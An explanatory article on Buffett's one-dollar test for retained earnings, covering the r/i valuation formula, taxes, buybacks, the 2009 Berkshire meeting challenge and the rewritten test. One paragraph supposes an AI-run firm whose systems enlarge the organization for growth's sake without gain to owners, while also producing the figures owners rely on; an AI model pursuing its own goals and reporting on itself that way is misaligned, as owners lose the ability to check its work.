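# The One-Dollar Test: Does Each Retained Dollar Create a Dollar of Owner Value?

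## What the one-dollar test asks

A company that earns a dollar of profit can reinvest it in the business or pay it out to its owners. Under the one-dollar test, the company should keep the dollar only if doing so will make the owners' stake worth at least a dollar more. The rule comes from Warren Buffett, who ran the American holding company Berkshire Hathaway for sixty years from 1965 and had it keep nearly all its profits. *In 1967, Warren Buffett Paid Berkshire Shareholders 10 Cents a Share* (South, 2026) reports only one dividend in that time, the ten cents of the title.

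Companies seldom hold the earnings they retain as cash. They buy machines, open shops or take over a competitor, and the owners end up with a share of whatever each dollar bought, which may be worth three dollars or thirty cents. The test looks easy to pass because the owners own the company that keeps the dollar, but a company can fail it by buying something worth less than it paid.

### The terms

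Profit, or earnings, is what remains of a year's sales after the company has covered its costs, including wages, interest, tax and depreciation, which is an allowance for wear on its equipment. The company keeps part of the profit as retained earnings and returns the rest to its owners as the payout, through dividends or buybacks. A dividend pays every owner the same amount of cash for each share. In a buyback, the company spends cash on its own shares, so the owners who sell get money and the others own a larger fraction of what is left.

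Whether a buyback helps the remaining owners depends on the price. Suppose a company is worth $1,000 and has 100 shares, so each share is worth $10, but the shares trade at $5. The company spends $100 to buy back 20 shares. It is now worth $900 and has 80 shares, each worth $11.25. If the shares had traded at $15, the buyback would have cost the remaining owners money. Buffett sometimes lists buybacks among the uses of retained earnings, but it is simpler to count them as payout because the cash leaves the company.

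Book value is the accountants' record of the owners' stake, which is what they paid in plus all the profit the company has kept since. Market value is the share price times the number of shares. When a company retains a dollar, its book value rises by a dollar regardless of how good the plan for the money is, while its market value rises by whatever investors think the plan is worth. *Warren Buffett’s 1983 Shareholder Letter* compares this to putting two children through college at the same cost. The two educations have the same book value, but the later payoff could be anything from zero to many times the cost.

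Buffett calls that payoff intrinsic value, which Berkshire Hathaway's *2009 Annual Report* defines as the cash that owners can take out of a business over its remaining life, discounted to what it is worth today. It is an estimate, and Buffett concedes in the report that he and his partner Charlie Munger would arrive at somewhat different figures from the same facts. In 1964, Berkshire's own book value was $19.46 a share, but nearly all of it was in textile mills that could not earn a decent return, so the intrinsic value of the shares was lower.

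The last term is the required return, the return owners could earn elsewhere at similar risk. *Warren Buffett’s 1984 Shareholder Letter* explains the idea with an imaginary bond that pays 10% a year forever. Each year the holder can take the interest in cash or in more of the same bonds. If comparable bonds pay 5%, a sensible holder takes the extra bonds, even if they need cash to live on, because the bonds would sell for more than the cash interest. If comparable bonds pay 15%, a sensible holder takes the cash. A shareholder is in much the same position, except that the return on reinvested profit is uncertain rather than set by contract, and someone else decides whether to reinvest.

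The return owners can get elsewhere can change a great deal. Buffett recalled in *Warren Buffett’s 1981 Shareholder Letter* that some decades earlier, a company earning 10% on its owners' capital had counted as a good business. The market would value a dollar reinvested in it at more than a dollar, because long-term taxable bonds paid only 5%. During 1981 such bonds yielded more than 16%. American companies were earning about 14% on their owners' capital, a few points more than ten years before, but Buffett judged that the typical one was no longer worth a hundred cents on the dollar to an individual who paid tax.

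### The test as Buffett wrote it

Buffett applied the test to other people's companies before he applied it to his own. Berkshire's insurance subsidiaries held stakes in businesses such as General Foods and The Washington Post, and under the accounting rules a company that owned less than 20% of another could generally report only the dividends it received. *Warren Buffett’s 1980 Shareholder Letter* gives the example of a 10% stake in a company earning $10 million. Berkshire would report $1 million if that company paid out all its earnings, $500,000 if it paid out half, and nothing if it reinvested everything. In 1980 Berkshire's share of the profits that such companies retained was larger than its own reported operating earnings. The value of those retained profits depended on how the companies used them.

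*Warren Buffett's 1982 Shareholder Letter* describes his job as choosing companies in which each retained dollar would eventually become at least a dollar of market value. Buffett thought he had done this overall, but very unevenly. Some holdings had turned a retained dollar into two or more, while in others retained earnings had not changed the share price or had even lowered it.

A year later Buffett applied the test to Berkshire. The 1983 letter opens with a list of principles for new shareholders, one of which commits Berkshire to checking whether, in the long run, keeping its profits "delivers shareholders at least $1 of market value for each $1 retained". Buffett reported that Berkshire had met the test so far, promised to keep applying it over rolling five-year periods, and warned that a company finds it harder to use retained earnings wisely as it grows. He later rewrote the five-year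 clause because a fall in the stock market could by itself cause Berkshire to fail the test.

Buffett argued for the test in his letter for 1984, dated February 25, 1985. He complains that companies announce a target payout of, say, 40% to 50% of earnings without analyzing why that share is best for the owners. He allows only one valid reason for keeping money that a company is free to pay out: a reasonable prospect that every dollar kept will create at least a dollar of market value for owners. He wants that prospect supported by a historical record if possible, or by a thoughtful analysis of the future where that is more appropriate. He adds that retained dollars will meet the test only if they earn extra profit at a rate equal to or above what investors can generally get elsewhere.

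The 1983 wording applies to past results and the 1984 wording to future decisions. A company with five excellent years behind it but no good ideas left would pass the 1983 test, yet it should still start paying out earnings. Buffett accepted this for Berkshire and said he would look at both its record and its prospects. If expected returns fell below the test's threshold, he said, Berkshire would distribute whatever unrestricted earnings it could not use well. He also did not want dividends to fluctuate with each quarter's results. Shareholders like steady dividends, so the test is meant to govern long-run policy rather than each dollar earned.

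A company can also invest a retained dollar outside the business that earned it. Buffett and Munger began with three companies, in textiles, department stores and trading stamps (which shops gave customers as a loyalty reward). By 1984 the textile business was earning almost nothing, the department stores had shrunk amid large losses, and stamp sales had dropped to about 5% of their former volume. Buffett wrote that if the three companies had paid out all their profits, they would almost certainly have had no earnings left, and perhaps no capital. That doesn't fully justify keeping the profits, because the shareholders would have had the cash instead. Retention was better for them only if Buffett invested the money better than they would have. He claimed that too, but it has to be checked by measurement.

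Berkshire still applies the rule. Greg Abel, Buffett's successor as chief executive, restated it in his first letter to shareholders, which an online archive mistitles *Warren Buffett’s 2025 Shareholder Letter*. Berkshire will pay no dividend as long as each retained dollar is reasonably likely to create more than a dollar of market value, and the board reviews the policy every year. Abel also said Berkshire will buy back shares when they trade below a conservative estimate of their intrinsic value.

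### Profit that a company cannot pay out

The test applies only to what Buffett calls unrestricted earnings. For example, a delivery firm with ten vans that each last five years replaces two a year. It bought the vans for $25,000 each, so it records $50,000 a year in depreciation, and it reports a profit of $100,000 after that charge. But a van now costs $35,000, so the two replacements cost $70,000, which is $20,000 more than the depreciation charge. The firm can therefore pay its owners at most $80,000 of the profit without borrowing or running fewer vans. The other $20,000 is restricted because the firm needs it to replace vans.

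A rival with the same vans might report a profit of only $20,000. All of it would be restricted, so the rival would have nothing to give its owners despite looking profitable in its accounts.

In his letter for 1984, Buffett defined restricted earnings as those that a company cannot distribute without weakening its sales volume, long-term competitive position or financial strength. His main concern was inflation. In 1981 he had compared it to a tapeworm that takes its daily meal from a company however healthy it is, because rising prices force the company to tie up more dollars in inventory, unpaid customer bills and equipment just to sell the same quantity. The worse the business, the larger the share of its profit that goes this way, so perversely, the companies with the least attractive uses for their owners' money have to keep the most of it.

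Buffett's example was Consolidated Edison, the New York utility. In the 1970s a punitive regulatory policy helped push its shares down to as little as a quarter of book value, and he reckoned that each dollar it retained became 25 cents of market value. It still reinvested most of its earnings. The 25-cent figure is rough because it applies the market's valuation of all the company's capital to the newest dollar, but the newest dollar was probably not doing much better. Berkshire had faced the same problem. In 1980 Buffett wrote that some businesses it had owned outright reported profits worth far less than a hundred cents on the dollar, because their existing assets would have deteriorated badly unless Berkshire reinvested all the profits.

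Separating restricted from unrestricted earnings takes judgment. In *Warren Buffett's 1986 Shareholder Letter*, Buffett proposed a related figure, "owner earnings", which is reported profit plus depreciation and similar non-cash charges, minus the average yearly spending a business needs to maintain its sales volume and competitive position. He admitted that the amount to subtract must be a guess, and sometimes a very difficult one. For See's Candies, Berkshire's boxed-chocolate subsidiary, he estimated that necessary spending exceeded depreciation by $500,000 to $1 million a year.

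A manager who would rather not pay a dividend can influence this guess by describing a lot of spending as necessary to stay competitive, and an outsider will struggle to prove otherwise. Calling earnings restricted also assumes that the business should carry on as it is, and sometimes it shouldn't. Berkshire, for example, closed its textile operation in the mid-1980s after struggling with it for twenty years.

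### Why managers keep the money anyway

Managers can choose whether to retain or pay out unrestricted earnings, and Buffett thought they often chose badly. In his letter for 1984, he wrote that they held on to money they could easily pay out partly to enlarge the corporate empires they ruled and partly to operate in exceptional financial comfort. He had discussed the first motive in more detail in 1981, when he was trying to explain why companies overpay for takeovers. Most organizations, he wrote, judge themselves and pay their managers by size far more than by any other measure. He added that the head of a *Fortune* 500 company, if asked where it ranks, will give its rank by sales and may not know its rank by profitability.

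Economists call the underlying conflict between managers and owners the agency problem. Managers decide how to use the retained money, but the owners bear the gains or losses. Suppose a chief executive retains $100 million and invests it at 5% when the owners could have earned 10% elsewhere. Profit rises by $5 million a year, but the owners give up $10 million a year to get it. Meanwhile, the company has more staff and sales and may well report a record year, and if the chief executive's pay follows size, it rises too. This can happen without theft or dishonesty, and the chief executive may sincerely believe that the company is doing well. Buffett's answer at Berkshire was for the managers to be owners. In 1984 he and Munger held 47% of the stock, and he said that they took their rewards as owners.

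All this is one man's observation, and Buffett gives no figures for how common such behavior is. He presents the motives he attributes to managers who make takeovers as things he and Munger "suspect". He was also writing to his own shareholders, to whom the comparison was flattering. Still, one of his observations is persuasive without statistics, because it compares how the same executives behave in two nearly identical situations. The head of a company with several divisions will tell Subsidiary A, which earns 5% on new capital, to send all its spare cash to the parent for investment in Subsidiary B, which earns 15%. He will expect a full account from any subsidiary that wants to keep its profits. Yet if his own long-term record on new capital is 5%, and investors can get 10% in the market, he is likely to go on paying whatever dividend the company or its industry has usually paid. Buffett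 remarks that such executives seldom give their shareholders the analysis they demand from their subsidiaries, although the shareholders own the parent just as the parent owns the subsidiaries.

Owners can't tell from a company's payout whether it is serving them well. Some payouts do owners no good. In 1981 Buffett described companies that sold new shares to some investors to pay dividends to others, and the letter on 1984 attacks "greenmail", in which managers use company cash to buy out a threatening shareholder at a high price to protect their own jobs. A company that pays nothing, however, may be serving its owners very well. Berkshire had paid no dividend for nearly sixty years when Abel reported that it held more than $370 billion in cash and US Treasury securities, and an owner can't tell from that amount whether the company was being patient or hoarding cash.

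The same uncertainty makes the test interesting for AI-run firms, companies in which AI systems make most of the decisions on spending, investment and operations. Such a firm might put every dollar it earns into computers, electricity and new lines of business, year after year. Its systems might be building something of great value to the owners, as Amazon's managers did through decades without a dividend. Or they might be enlarging the organization because they have come to pursue growth, with no matching gain for the owners. The payout is zero in both cases, so owners can tell them apart only by finding out what the retained money has become worth. That may be harder when the systems that spend the money also produce the figures.

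## Why a retained dollar can be worth more or less than a dollar

A retained dollar's value to the owners depends on the return the company earns on it, r, and the return the owners require, i. Suppose the company spends the dollar on equipment and pays out the yearly profit left after covering the cost of replacing the equipment as it wears out. The owners then receive r dollars a year forever. To get the same income elsewhere, they would have to invest r/i dollars at a return of i, so the retained dollar is worth r/i dollars to them.

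Discounting gives the same answer. A payment of r is worth r/(1 + i) today if it comes in one year and r/(1 + i)² if it comes in two, and the endless series of annual payments adds up to r/i. The retained dollar is therefore worth a dollar when the two rates are equal, and $1.33 when the company earns 12% and the owners require 9%.

The formula fits Buffett's imaginary 10% bond exactly, because the bond's return is certain. He gave no prices for it, but they can be calculated. When comparable bonds yield 5%, new bonds with a face value of $1 pay ten cents a year and sell for 0.10/0.05, or $2.00. When comparable bonds yield 15%, they sell for about $0.67. A holder who is due $10 of interest can therefore take it in new bonds and sell them for $20 when rates are 5%, but for only $6.67 when rates are 15%. Buffett pointed out that when rates are 15%, even a holder who wants more 10% bonds should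 take the cash, because the bonds sell at a discount in the market. The $10 would buy bonds with a face value of $15.

At Consolidated Edison, a retained dollar became about 25 cents of market value. Investors were pricing the company as if it would earn a quarter of the return they required, such as a hypothetical 3% when they wanted 12%. Fear of what regulators might do next presumably lowered the price as well.

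The r in the formula is the return on the newest dollar, which may be far below what the company earns on the rest of its capital. Suppose owners require 10% and a company has $100 million of profit to invest. It can put $60 million into projects earning 20%, but the best projects it can find for the other $40 million earn only 5%. If it invests everything, it earns 14% on average, and the $100 million becomes worth $140 million. The total passes the test comfortably even though the last $40 million becomes worth only $20 million, because the first $60 million becomes worth $120 million. If the company paid out the $40 million instead, its owners would have $160 million in all.

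The general rule is that a company should set its investment budget so that the marginal return equals the return the market requires on its shares. The economists Gordon and Shapiro stated this rule in 1956 and credited it to earlier work. Economists now use the term "marginal q" for the value created per dollar of new investment, which equals r/i in this simple case.

### Money that compounds inside the company

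Many companies also reinvest the profit they earn on a retained dollar. If the dollar compounds at r for n years and the company then pays it all out, the owners receive (1 + r)^n. If they had invested the dollar themselves at i, it would have grown to (1 + i)^n. The retained dollar is therefore worth ((1 + r)/(1 + i))^n today.

At a required return of 9%, a dollar in the owners' hands grows to $2.37 in ten years. In a company earning 12%, it grows to $3.11, so the retained dollar is worth $3.11/$2.37, or about $1.31, today. In a company earning 6%, it grows to $1.79 and is worth about $0.76 today. The table gives today's value of one retained dollar at several company returns and the same required return.

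| Company's return | Yearly profit, forever | Lump sum after 10 years | Lump sum after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $0.44 | $0.63 | $0.24 |
| 6% | $0.67 | $0.76 | $0.43 |
| 9% | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 12% | $1.33 | $1.31 | $2.26 |

A gap between the two rates matters more the longer the company keeps the money. The owners also have to receive the lump sum eventually. If a company compounded forever without paying a dividend, buying back shares or being sold, its owners would have a growing claim on cash they never received. They could sell their shares, but only to someone who expected the cash to come one day.

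A company can destroy value in this way while its profits rise every year. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year and could pay all of it out indefinitely, but instead retains everything and earns 4% on the new money. Profit rises to $104 million in the second year, $108 million in the third and $148 million in the eleventh. Earnings per share rise at the same rate, because the number of shares hasn't changed.

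Owners who require a 9% return lose on every dollar retained. The first $100 million retained adds $4 million a year to profit forever, which is worth $44 million at 9%, or 44 cents on the dollar. If the company retains all its profits for ten years and pays out all profits after that, it is worth $695 million at the outset, compared with $1,111 million if it pays out all its profits from the start.

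Retention reduces total profit only if the new investments lose money. Growing profit therefore shows at most that r is above zero, while the test requires r to be at least i.

### When payout makes no difference

If r equals i, the retained dollar is worth exactly a dollar, and the owners have no reason to care whether the company keeps it. In 1961 the economists Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani proved more broadly that, in a market without taxes or trading costs, once a company has settled what it will invest in, the size of its dividend does not affect its value to its owners.

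NYU Stern's *When Are Dividends Irrelevant?* illustrates the result with an imaginary furniture maker, LongLast. It earns $100 million after tax and needs $50 million of that for new investment, leaving $50 million to pay out. All three amounts grow by 5% a year and investors require a 10% return, so the business is worth $50 million × 1.05/(0.10 − 0.05), or $1,050 million. The formula subtracts the growth rate from the required return because the payments keep rising. There are 105 million shares, so after LongLast pays the $50 million dividend, the owner of one share has about 48 cents in cash and a share worth $10.00.

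If LongLast pays $100 million instead, it has to sell $50 million of new shares to fund its investments. The old shareholders get 95 cents per share in cash, and each share falls to $9.52. If LongLast pays nothing and keeps the spare $50 million, they get no cash and each share is worth $10.48. The total of cash and share value is $10.48 per share in all three cases.

The proof needs several assumptions, including that new shares sell at a fair price and that selling shares costs nothing. The most important assumption here is that managers do not waste the cash they keep, which is what the one-dollar test is meant to check. When LongLast pays no dividend, the $50 million it keeps is still worth $50 million only because the company invests it at the required 10%. If it spent the money on an expansion earning 5% forever, the $50 million would be worth $25 million and the share $10.24, so shareholders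 would be 24 cents a share worse off.

DeAngelo and DeAngelo (2006) made a similar objection in *The irrelevance of the MM dividend irrelevance theorem*. They argued that the theorem's assumptions together force a company to pay out all its free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, in every period, so the theorem can't show that paying out less is harmless.

Douglas Diamond, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, disagreed in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* (2015). He thought Miller and Modigliani would have accepted the point about retained cash, because a company that holds on to spare cash has decided to invest in cash, and the theorem applies to companies whose investments are already fixed. On his reading, the activists pressing Apple, Microsoft and Cisco to return money at the time were questioning an investment policy. The disagreement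 is mostly about what the 1961 paper said. Both sides accept that keeping money can change what a company is worth to its owners, which is all the test requires.

The no-waste assumption can apply to very large sums. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz (2004), in *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity*, calculated that without their past dividends, the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002 would have held $1.8 trillion in cash (51% of their total assets) instead of $160 billion (6%). Those dividends made no difference to the owners only if managers would have looked after the whole $1.8 trillion as well as the owners could.

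### Taxes lower the hurdle and risk raises it

Taxes usually favor retention. An owner who pays 20% tax on dividends keeps 80 cents of each dollar paid out. If the company had kept the dollar and the share price had risen by 90 cents, that owner would have been better off, at least until the tax on the gain came due.

The advantage is smaller if the company eventually pays the money out as a dividend, because the owner then pays the 20% tax later and on a larger sum. The remaining advantage comes from the tax on the owner's other investments. Suppose the owner can earn 9% elsewhere but loses a fifth of that to tax each year, which leaves 7.2%. A dollar of dividend becomes 80 cents after tax and grows to $1.60 in ten years. If the company instead keeps the dollar and earns 8% on it after its own taxes, it can pay out $2.16 after ten years, leaving the owner $1.73 after tax. The owner comes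 out ahead even though the company earned less than the 9% available in the market, because the company only has to beat the 7.2% this owner would earn after tax.

A pension fund that pays no tax still needs a 9% return on retained earnings, so a company with both taxed and untaxed owners has no single hurdle rate. Buffett's requirement that each retained dollar add a full dollar of market value is stricter than many taxpaying owners need.

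Economists disagree about how much dividend taxes affect corporate investment. On the traditional view, the tax makes investment less rewarding for shareholders, so companies invest less. Supporters of the "new view" reply that retained profit faces the same tax whether a company pays it out now or later, so the tax gives the company no reason to change how it invests that profit. In 1984 Poterba and Summers used British evidence to reject the new view and concluded that dividend taxes reduce corporate investment. But Yagan (2015), in *Capital Tax Reform and the Real Economy*, used corporate tax returns from 1996 to 2008 to study the large US dividend tax cut of 2003, and estimated that it caused no change in corporate investment.

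The 2003 cut did change payouts. In an article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Raj Chetty and Emmanuel Saez write that dividends rose immediately and substantially, and that the rise came from companies whose top executives or directors owned many shares. Neither of the two older views explains this well. Chetty and Saez (2010), in *Dividend and Corporate Taxation in an Agency Model of the Firm*, proposed that managers and shareholders want different things, and that a dividend tax leads managers to keep more of the profit and spend it on unproductive investments such as pet projects. If that is right, the tax lowers the return needed to justify retaining profit, but also encourages managers to retain profit for investments that earn even less than that. Yagan's result is a little awkward for this explanation, because companies that gave up pet projects to pay dividends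 should have invested less. But some of the waste may have been perks, which would not count as investment.

Owners require a higher return on riskier investments, which lowers the value of a retained dollar. Buffett's 10% bond is free of risk, so it should be compared with other risk-free bonds. If those yield 5%, his bond is worth $2.00 for each dollar invested. A new line of business with an even chance of earning 20% or nothing also returns 10% on average, but owners would not accept 5% for that much risk. If shares of similar risk return 12%, a dollar put into the new business is worth 83 cents.

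The investment may also fail outright. If it has a probability p of failing each year, the retained dollar is worth r(1 − p)/(i + p). When the investment earns 12% while it lasts (r) and the required return is 9% (i), a 3% yearly chance of failure lowers the dollar's value from $1.33 to $0.97.

Nobody can look up the required return for a particular company, and small differences in it can decide whether a retained dollar is worth more or less than a dollar. If the company expects to earn 10%, a retained dollar is worth $1.25 to someone who requires 8% and 83 cents to someone who requires 12%, and both could be reasonable. The return on retained money, r, is also uncertain. It is hard to work out from a company's accounts even for past years, and Buffett conceded that owners have to guess at future returns. A manager who wants to keep the money can make optimistic assumptions about both numbers.

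### Selling shares instead of taking a dividend

A company that retains all its earnings pays nothing to owners who need cash to live on. Buffett responded to this complaint in his letter in Berkshire Hathaway's 2012 annual report by comparing a regular dividend with regularly selling a few shares.

In his example, two people own equal halves of a business with a net worth of $2 million. It earns 12% a year on that, or $240,000, and can earn the same rate on whatever it reinvests. Outsiders are always willing to buy shares at 125% of net worth, so each half is worth $1.25 million.

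Under the dividend plan, the business pays out a third of its profit. Each owner gets $40,000 in the first year, and the business keeps $160,000. Its net worth, the dividends and the value of the shares all grow by 8% a year. Under Buffett's "sell-off" plan, the business keeps all its profit and grows by 12% a year, and each owner sells 3.2% of their shares annually. The first sale also brings each owner $40,000. After ten years the two plans compare as follows:

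| After ten years | Dividend | Sell-off |
|---|---|---|
| Net worth of the business | $4,317,850 | $6,211,696 |
| Each owner's share of it | 50% | 36.12% |
| Market value of each owner's shares | $2,698,656 | $2,804,425 |
| Each owner's cash in the following year | $86,357 | about $89,700 |

The sell-off plan leaves each owner with about 4% more cash and 4% more capital than a dividend would. Buffett adds that it lets owners choose how much cash to take. Berkshire had some 600,000 shareholders, and any fixed dividend would have been too high for some and too low for others. An owner who didn't want the dividend could use it to buy more shares, but only after paying tax on it, and the shares would cost 125% of net worth. A shareholder owes tax on the whole dividend, but only on the gain when selling shares. Someone who sells $40,000 of shares that cost $25,000 pays tax on $15,000.

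Buffett cited his own Berkshire holding as evidence that regularly disposing of shares need not shrink an investment. For seven years he had given away about 4¼% of his shares annually, reducing his holding from the equivalent of 712 million Class B shares to 529 million. The book value of his holding had still risen from $28.2 billion to $40.2 billion.

The example works only if the business keeps earning 12% on the profit it retains and buyers keep paying an average of 125% of net worth. The 4% advantage comes from the price premium. At 125%, an owner who needs a dollar gives up only 80 cents of net worth by selling shares, while a dollar of dividend takes a full dollar out of the business. If the shares sold at net worth, selling would have no advantage over a dividend, and below net worth, the owner would give up more by selling. A Consolidated Edison shareholder selling at a quarter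 of net worth would have given up $4 of net worth for every dollar of cash.

The 12% return gives buyers a reason to pay the premium. By the r/i formula, a business that earns 12% is worth 125% of its net worth to owners who require 9.6%. If returns on new money fell well below that, the premium would probably disappear, and the owners would be selling shares at poor prices just when a dividend would have been better for them.

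Buffett thought both conditions were reasonable for Berkshire, "though certainly not assured". He also wrote in the same letter that Berkshire had raised its price limit for share buybacks in December 2012 because a large block had become available at about 116% of book value. At that price, the seller in his example would be only about 1% ahead after ten years.

Owners who sell shares also give up control, which they would keep if they took a dividend instead. In Buffett's example, outsiders hold nearly 28% of the business after ten years of sales, and the two original owners lose their majority in the twenty-second year.

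## Measuring with share prices, and how Berkshire rewrote its own test

The r/i formula depends on two rates that nobody can observe. Investors form their own views of both rates when they decide what to pay for a share, so an owner can compare the profit a company has already retained with the rise in its market value. For 26 years Berkshire promised to judge itself this way, until Buffett decided that he had worded the promise badly.

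### The calculation

The owner first picks a window, such as five years, and adds up the company's profit over that time. Subtracting dividends and buybacks gives the retained profit. The owner then calculates the change in the company's market value over the same window. If the company issued new shares during that time, the owner subtracts their value at issue, because that part of the change did not come from retained profit. Dividing the remaining change by the retained profit gives the market value created per retained dollar.

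For example, suppose a company's market value rises from $2,000 million to $2,900 million in five years. Over that time it earns $800 million and spends $150 million on dividends and $150 million on buybacks, so it retains $500 million. It also issues $200 million of new shares to buy a rival. Without those shares, its market value would have risen by about $700 million, so each retained dollar created $1.40 of market value.

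Buybacks need no further correction, because a company's market value falls by roughly the amount it spends on its own shares. An owner who counts buybacks as a use of retained earnings, as Buffett sometimes does, has to add $150 million to both figures, which gives $850 million divided by $650 million, or about $1.31.

A quicker method is to compare the rise in the price of one share with the profit retained per share. It needs no separate adjustment for new shares or buybacks, as long as the company issued and repurchased shares at fair prices.

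### When the price multiple changes

The result depends heavily on the share price on the first and last days of the period. Suppose a company has a book value of $1,000 million and its shares sell for 1.5 times book, so its market value is $1,500 million. It retains $500 million over five years, which raises its book value to $1,500 million. If the shares still sell for 1.5 times book, its market value is now $2,250 million, and each retained dollar has created $1.50 of market value.

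If the business performs the same but the multiple falls to 1.1, the market value is $1,650 million, only $150 million more than at the start, or $0.30 per retained dollar. If the multiple instead rises to 2.0, the market value is $3,000 million, a gain of $1,500 million, or $3.00 per retained dollar.

A formula separates the two effects. If the company starts with book value B and retains R while the multiple moves from m₀ to m₁, the market value created per retained dollar is:

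m₁ + (m₁ − m₀) × B/R

The first term is what the market pays for each new dollar of book value. The second is the change in the price of the capital the company already had. In the example, B is twice R, so a fall of 0.4 in the multiple takes 80 cents off the result, and the company fails the test if the multiple drops below 1.33.

A longer window reduces the distortion because R grows while B stays the same. The table shows the result per retained dollar if the same company retains $100 million a year.

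| Window | Multiple falls to 1.1 | Multiple stays at 1.5 | Multiple rises to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −$2.90 | $1.50 | $7.00 |
| 5 years | $0.30 | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| 20 years | $0.90 | $1.50 | $2.25 |

The company in the first column still fails the test after twenty years. In Berkshire's 2009 annual report, Buffett warned that foolishly high or low share prices at the start or end of a ten-year period can greatly distort the comparison. He cited Steve Ballmer at Microsoft and Jeff Immelt at General Electric, who both took over when their companies' shares were at "nosebleed prices".

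But the multiple may also fall because investors have realized that the company's new factories will never earn much, and then the low result is correct. Checking whether other companies' shares fell at the same time helps to distinguish this from a change of mood, but not conclusively.

The calculation also leaves out what the owners could have earned elsewhere. If the company in the example retains all its profit and its market value rises from $1,500 million to $2,000 million, it passes the test with $1.00 of market value per retained dollar. Yet its owners have earned only 5.9% a year. At the starting price of 1.5 times book, investors already expected the company to invest well, so a dollar of market value for each retained dollar was a disappointment.

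### The question at the 2009 meeting

At Berkshire's annual meeting in May 2009, the journalist Carol Loomis read out a question from Peter Sargent, who had applied Buffett's rolling test to the five years from 2004 to 2008. Buffett Knowledge Map's transcript, *2009 Annual Meeting*, gives his figures. Berkshire had earned $29,207 a share over that period and retained all of it. The shares had closed 2003 at $84,250, so they needed to reach $113,457 by the end of 2008 to pass. They closed that year at $96,600, which meant each retained dollar had created about 42 cents of market value. Sargent asked whether Berkshire would now pay a dividend.

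Buffett said Sargent was "absolutely right" about the value on that date. He said Berkshire would have made a loss if it had sold on December 31, 2008 all the stocks, bonds and businesses it had bought in those five years.

He did raise one technical objection, which was that Berkshire's reported profit included gains on investments that had risen before the five years began. Accountants counted those gains as profit only when Berkshire sold the investments, but the gains were already part of Berkshire's assets in 2003, so Sargent's total overstated what Berkshire had newly retained. Berkshire's published growth rates imply that its book value rose by only about $20,000 a share over the period, although falling stock prices in 2008 explain part of the gap between that figure and Sargent's total. Even measured against $20,000, the share price rose by only 62 cents on the dollar.

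Buffett then pointed to Berkshire's book value, which had never grown more slowly than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over any five-year period. The shares also still sold for more than book value, so he argued that every dollar Berkshire had ever retained was worth more than a dollar in the market. Munger said he didn't get too excited about "oddball things that happen once every 50 years". According to an audience member's notes, *2009 Berkshire Hathaway Annual Meeting* (The Inoculated Investor, 2009), Buffett accepted that if such results continued, one could argue that Berkshire had missed its goals.

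Sargent's result depended heavily on the end date. *Berkshire's Performance vs. the S&P 500*, the table that opens Berkshire Hathaway's annual report for 2014, shows that the shares lost 31.8% in 2008. They must have been at about $141,600 at the end of 2007, some $57,400 above their price at the end of 2003. Dividing that gain by the same $29,207 of profit gives almost $2 per retained dollar.

Most of the shortfall came from a drop in the price-to-book multiple, from about 1.67 at the end of 2003 to 1.37 at the end of 2008. At the 2003 multiple, the shares would have closed 2008 at about $117,700, and each retained dollar would have created $1.14 of market value. Investors marked down stocks broadly that year, and the S&P 500 lost 37% including dividends.

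### The replacement

Buffett rewrote the test in the next annual report. He told Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders that he should have worded the five-year sentence differently and had not noticed the error until he heard the question at the meeting. He explained that when the stock market falls sharply, the premium of Berkshire's share price over its book value can shrink, causing Berkshire to fail the test as he had "improperly formulated" it. He added that Berkshire had fallen far short as early as 1971–75, well before he wrote the principle down.

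The new test requires that, over five years, Berkshire's book value grow by more than the S&P 500 and its shares consistently sell for more than book value. If Berkshire meets both conditions, Buffett wrote, retaining earnings has made sense.

The record for 1971–75 supports his complaint about the old wording. Berkshire's share price ended the five years at about $41, almost exactly where it began, so by the old calculation its retained profits had created no value. Its book value rose by 91%, though, against a 17% return on the S&P 500. Over the next five years the share price rose about tenfold. If shareholders had used the test to insist on dividends at the end of 1975, they would have taken money out of Berkshire just before its best use of that money showed up in the share price.

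But Berkshire also fails the new test for 1971–75, which Buffett did not mention. Its shares fell to about half of book value by the end of 1974 and to an even smaller fraction a year later. A test that requires the share price to stay above a certain level still depends on market sentiment. Berkshire's shares have usually sold well above book value since then, so only a very large fall would change the result.

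### Why a premium to book value is weak evidence

The premium of share price over book value measures the average value of all the company's capital, old and new, so good investments from decades ago can hide bad ones from last year. Buffett was therefore wrong to infer that every retained dollar is worth more than a dollar if the shares always sell for more than book value. *Buffett Clarifies Retained Earnings Policy* (2010), an article by a Berkshire shareholder on The Rational Walk, made this objection soon after the change.

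Suppose a company earns 20% a year on a book value of $1,000 million and its owners require 10%. If investors expect it to pay out all its profit, it is worth $2,000 million, or twice book. The company then retains all its profit but earns only 4% on the new money. After five years it has retained $1,083 million. Each of those dollars is worth 40 cents by the r/i formula, so if the company pays out its profit from then on, it is worth $2,433 million.

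The shares still sell for 1.17 times book value, so the company meets Buffett's second condition. Its book value has grown by 108%, so it also meets the first condition unless the S&P 500 has more than doubled. Yet it has turned $1,083 million of its owners' money into $433 million. If it continues this way, the premium will last until the eighth year, and by then the owners will have lost about $1,000 million.

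The first condition misses the problem because retained profit adds to book value however badly the company invests it. A company with a very profitable old business can increase its book value quickly just by not paying dividends. The old calculation would have found the problem in the first five years, because it compares the $1,083 million retained with the $433 million rise in market value. Although its estimate is noisy, it measures the right quantity, unlike the steadier premium to book.

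The Rational Walk also thought the second condition set the bar too low. Buffett had said Berkshire was worth far more than its book value, so a price of 1.0 or 1.1 times book would almost certainly mean the shares were too cheap. A future chief executive could still cite that price as evidence that retention was working.

### Berkshire fails the new test

Berkshire failed the new test after four years. From 2009 to 2013 its book value rose by 91%, while the S&P 500 returned 128%. Berkshire had beaten the index in every earlier five-year period since 1965.

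The comparison was somewhat unfair to Berkshire. Its figures are after tax and the index's are before tax, which puts Berkshire at a disadvantage whenever stocks rise. Book value also left out a large part of Berkshire's gains. The Rational Walk's *An Examination of Berkshire Hathaway’s Retained Earnings Test* (2014), which predicted the failure weeks before Berkshire published its results, gives the example of BNSF, the railroad Berkshire finished buying in February 2010. Shares in Union Pacific, the most similar listed railroad, had since risen more than 170%. BNSF had presumably become much more valuable too, but Berkshire's accounts recorded only the profit the railroad had retained.

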